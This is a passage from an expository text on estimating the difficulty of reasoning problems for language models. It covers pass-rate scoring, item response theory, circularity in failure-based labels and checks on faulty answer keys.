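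A more serious worry is that the estimate could partly reflect difficulty. If a model often fails a task for reasons unrelated to depth, both of its runs at a sufficient cap may fail, which raises *D* and makes a hard task look deep. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that DeepSeek had solved in both of its first runs, and the correlations became stronger (−0.43 on the human-curated tasks and −0.39 on their own). This is reassuring, but two successes are a weak filter. A model that solves a task 70% of the time will pass both first runs 49% of the time, and will then fail both runs at a sufficient cap 9% of the time.

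The audit also can't measure the 314 of 610 synthetic tasks that the model never solved, so the 94% figure covers slightly less than half of the sample. Across the whole sample, we know only that 46% of tasks can be done in three turns. The unsolved tasks may include many of the deepest ones, especially in FACET and RST, where the model failed about three quarters of the time. Runs on unsolved tasks weren't especially long, but a failed run may have stopped too early. It would be safer to conclude that most of the synthetic tasks DeepSeek can solve are shallow.

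### Defining difficulty by pass rate

Many researchers avoid these problems by defining a hard problem as one that models get wrong. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, use the simplest version:

difficulty = number of reference models that fail / number of reference models

A problem's difficulty can be scored as the fraction of models that fail it, so a problem that six of eight models fail scores 0.75. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.35 with human difficulty labels on one set of math competition problems and 0.54 on another. The scores depend on which models are in the reference group.

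Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, refines this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each problem together. In its basic form, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty *b* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

so it has a 50% chance when the two are equal and about a 12% chance when the problem is two units harder than the model is able. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer this to a raw failure rate because it should matter which models fail. But if every model attempts every problem, the basic form ranks problems in exactly the same order as the failure rate does. Its main advantage comes when different models have attempted different problems.

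A model's pass rate on a problem is a very good predictor of whether its other attempts at that problem will succeed. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 and predicts whether each is correct from the model's other attempts at the same problem, of which there is usually only one. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, this method ranks the correct one higher about 87% of the time, without reading the question or the reasoning. Difficulty ratings can also carry over to new models. Kordi and colleagues calculated their ratings without using Qwen3 models, and those models' accuracy still fell consistently as the rated difficulty rose.

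Difficulty labels are also useful for choosing training problems, since a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. *CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to revise terminal tasks until a stronger model passed and a weaker one failed. All the tasks were solvable, but only 19% met this condition at first. A small model trained on solutions to the revised tasks scored 30.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 17.6% after training on unrevised tasks.

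However, this definition is circular as a test of reasoning. If questions are labeled "hard" because models fail them, accuracy has to be lower on hard questions than on easy ones, whatever causes the failures. Suppose ten models guess the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. By chance, about 55 questions will get at least eight wrong answers. If we label those "hard", the models' accuracy on them will be 20% or less, even though no question is harder than any other.

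Testing a model that didn't help set the labels removes this kind of luck. Bao and colleagues do this by leaving each model out of the difficulty scores they compare it with. But if a question's answer key is wrong, a good new model will fail it just as the old ones did, and the question will keep its label of "very hard". The same is true if the question contains an ambiguous sentence or a universal statement that begins with "something".

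Researchers who filter problems by pass rate also need to check the problems themselves. *SABRE* (2026) keeps only the image questions that a model gets wrong, and requires a person to verify each one because the fault may lie in the question or its reference answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a question that a weak model answers correctly more often than a strong one as a likely sign of a wrong answer key. The builder of a synthetic benchmark can use an exact solver to rule out most wrong reference answers, but the solver won't catch badly worded questions.

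The two kinds of label are most useful when compared. If most models fail a problem that needs only two steps, the builder should read its text for a misleading phrase and check the translation from logic into English. If weak models easily solve a problem that is supposed to need fifteen steps, the builder should look for a shortcut.
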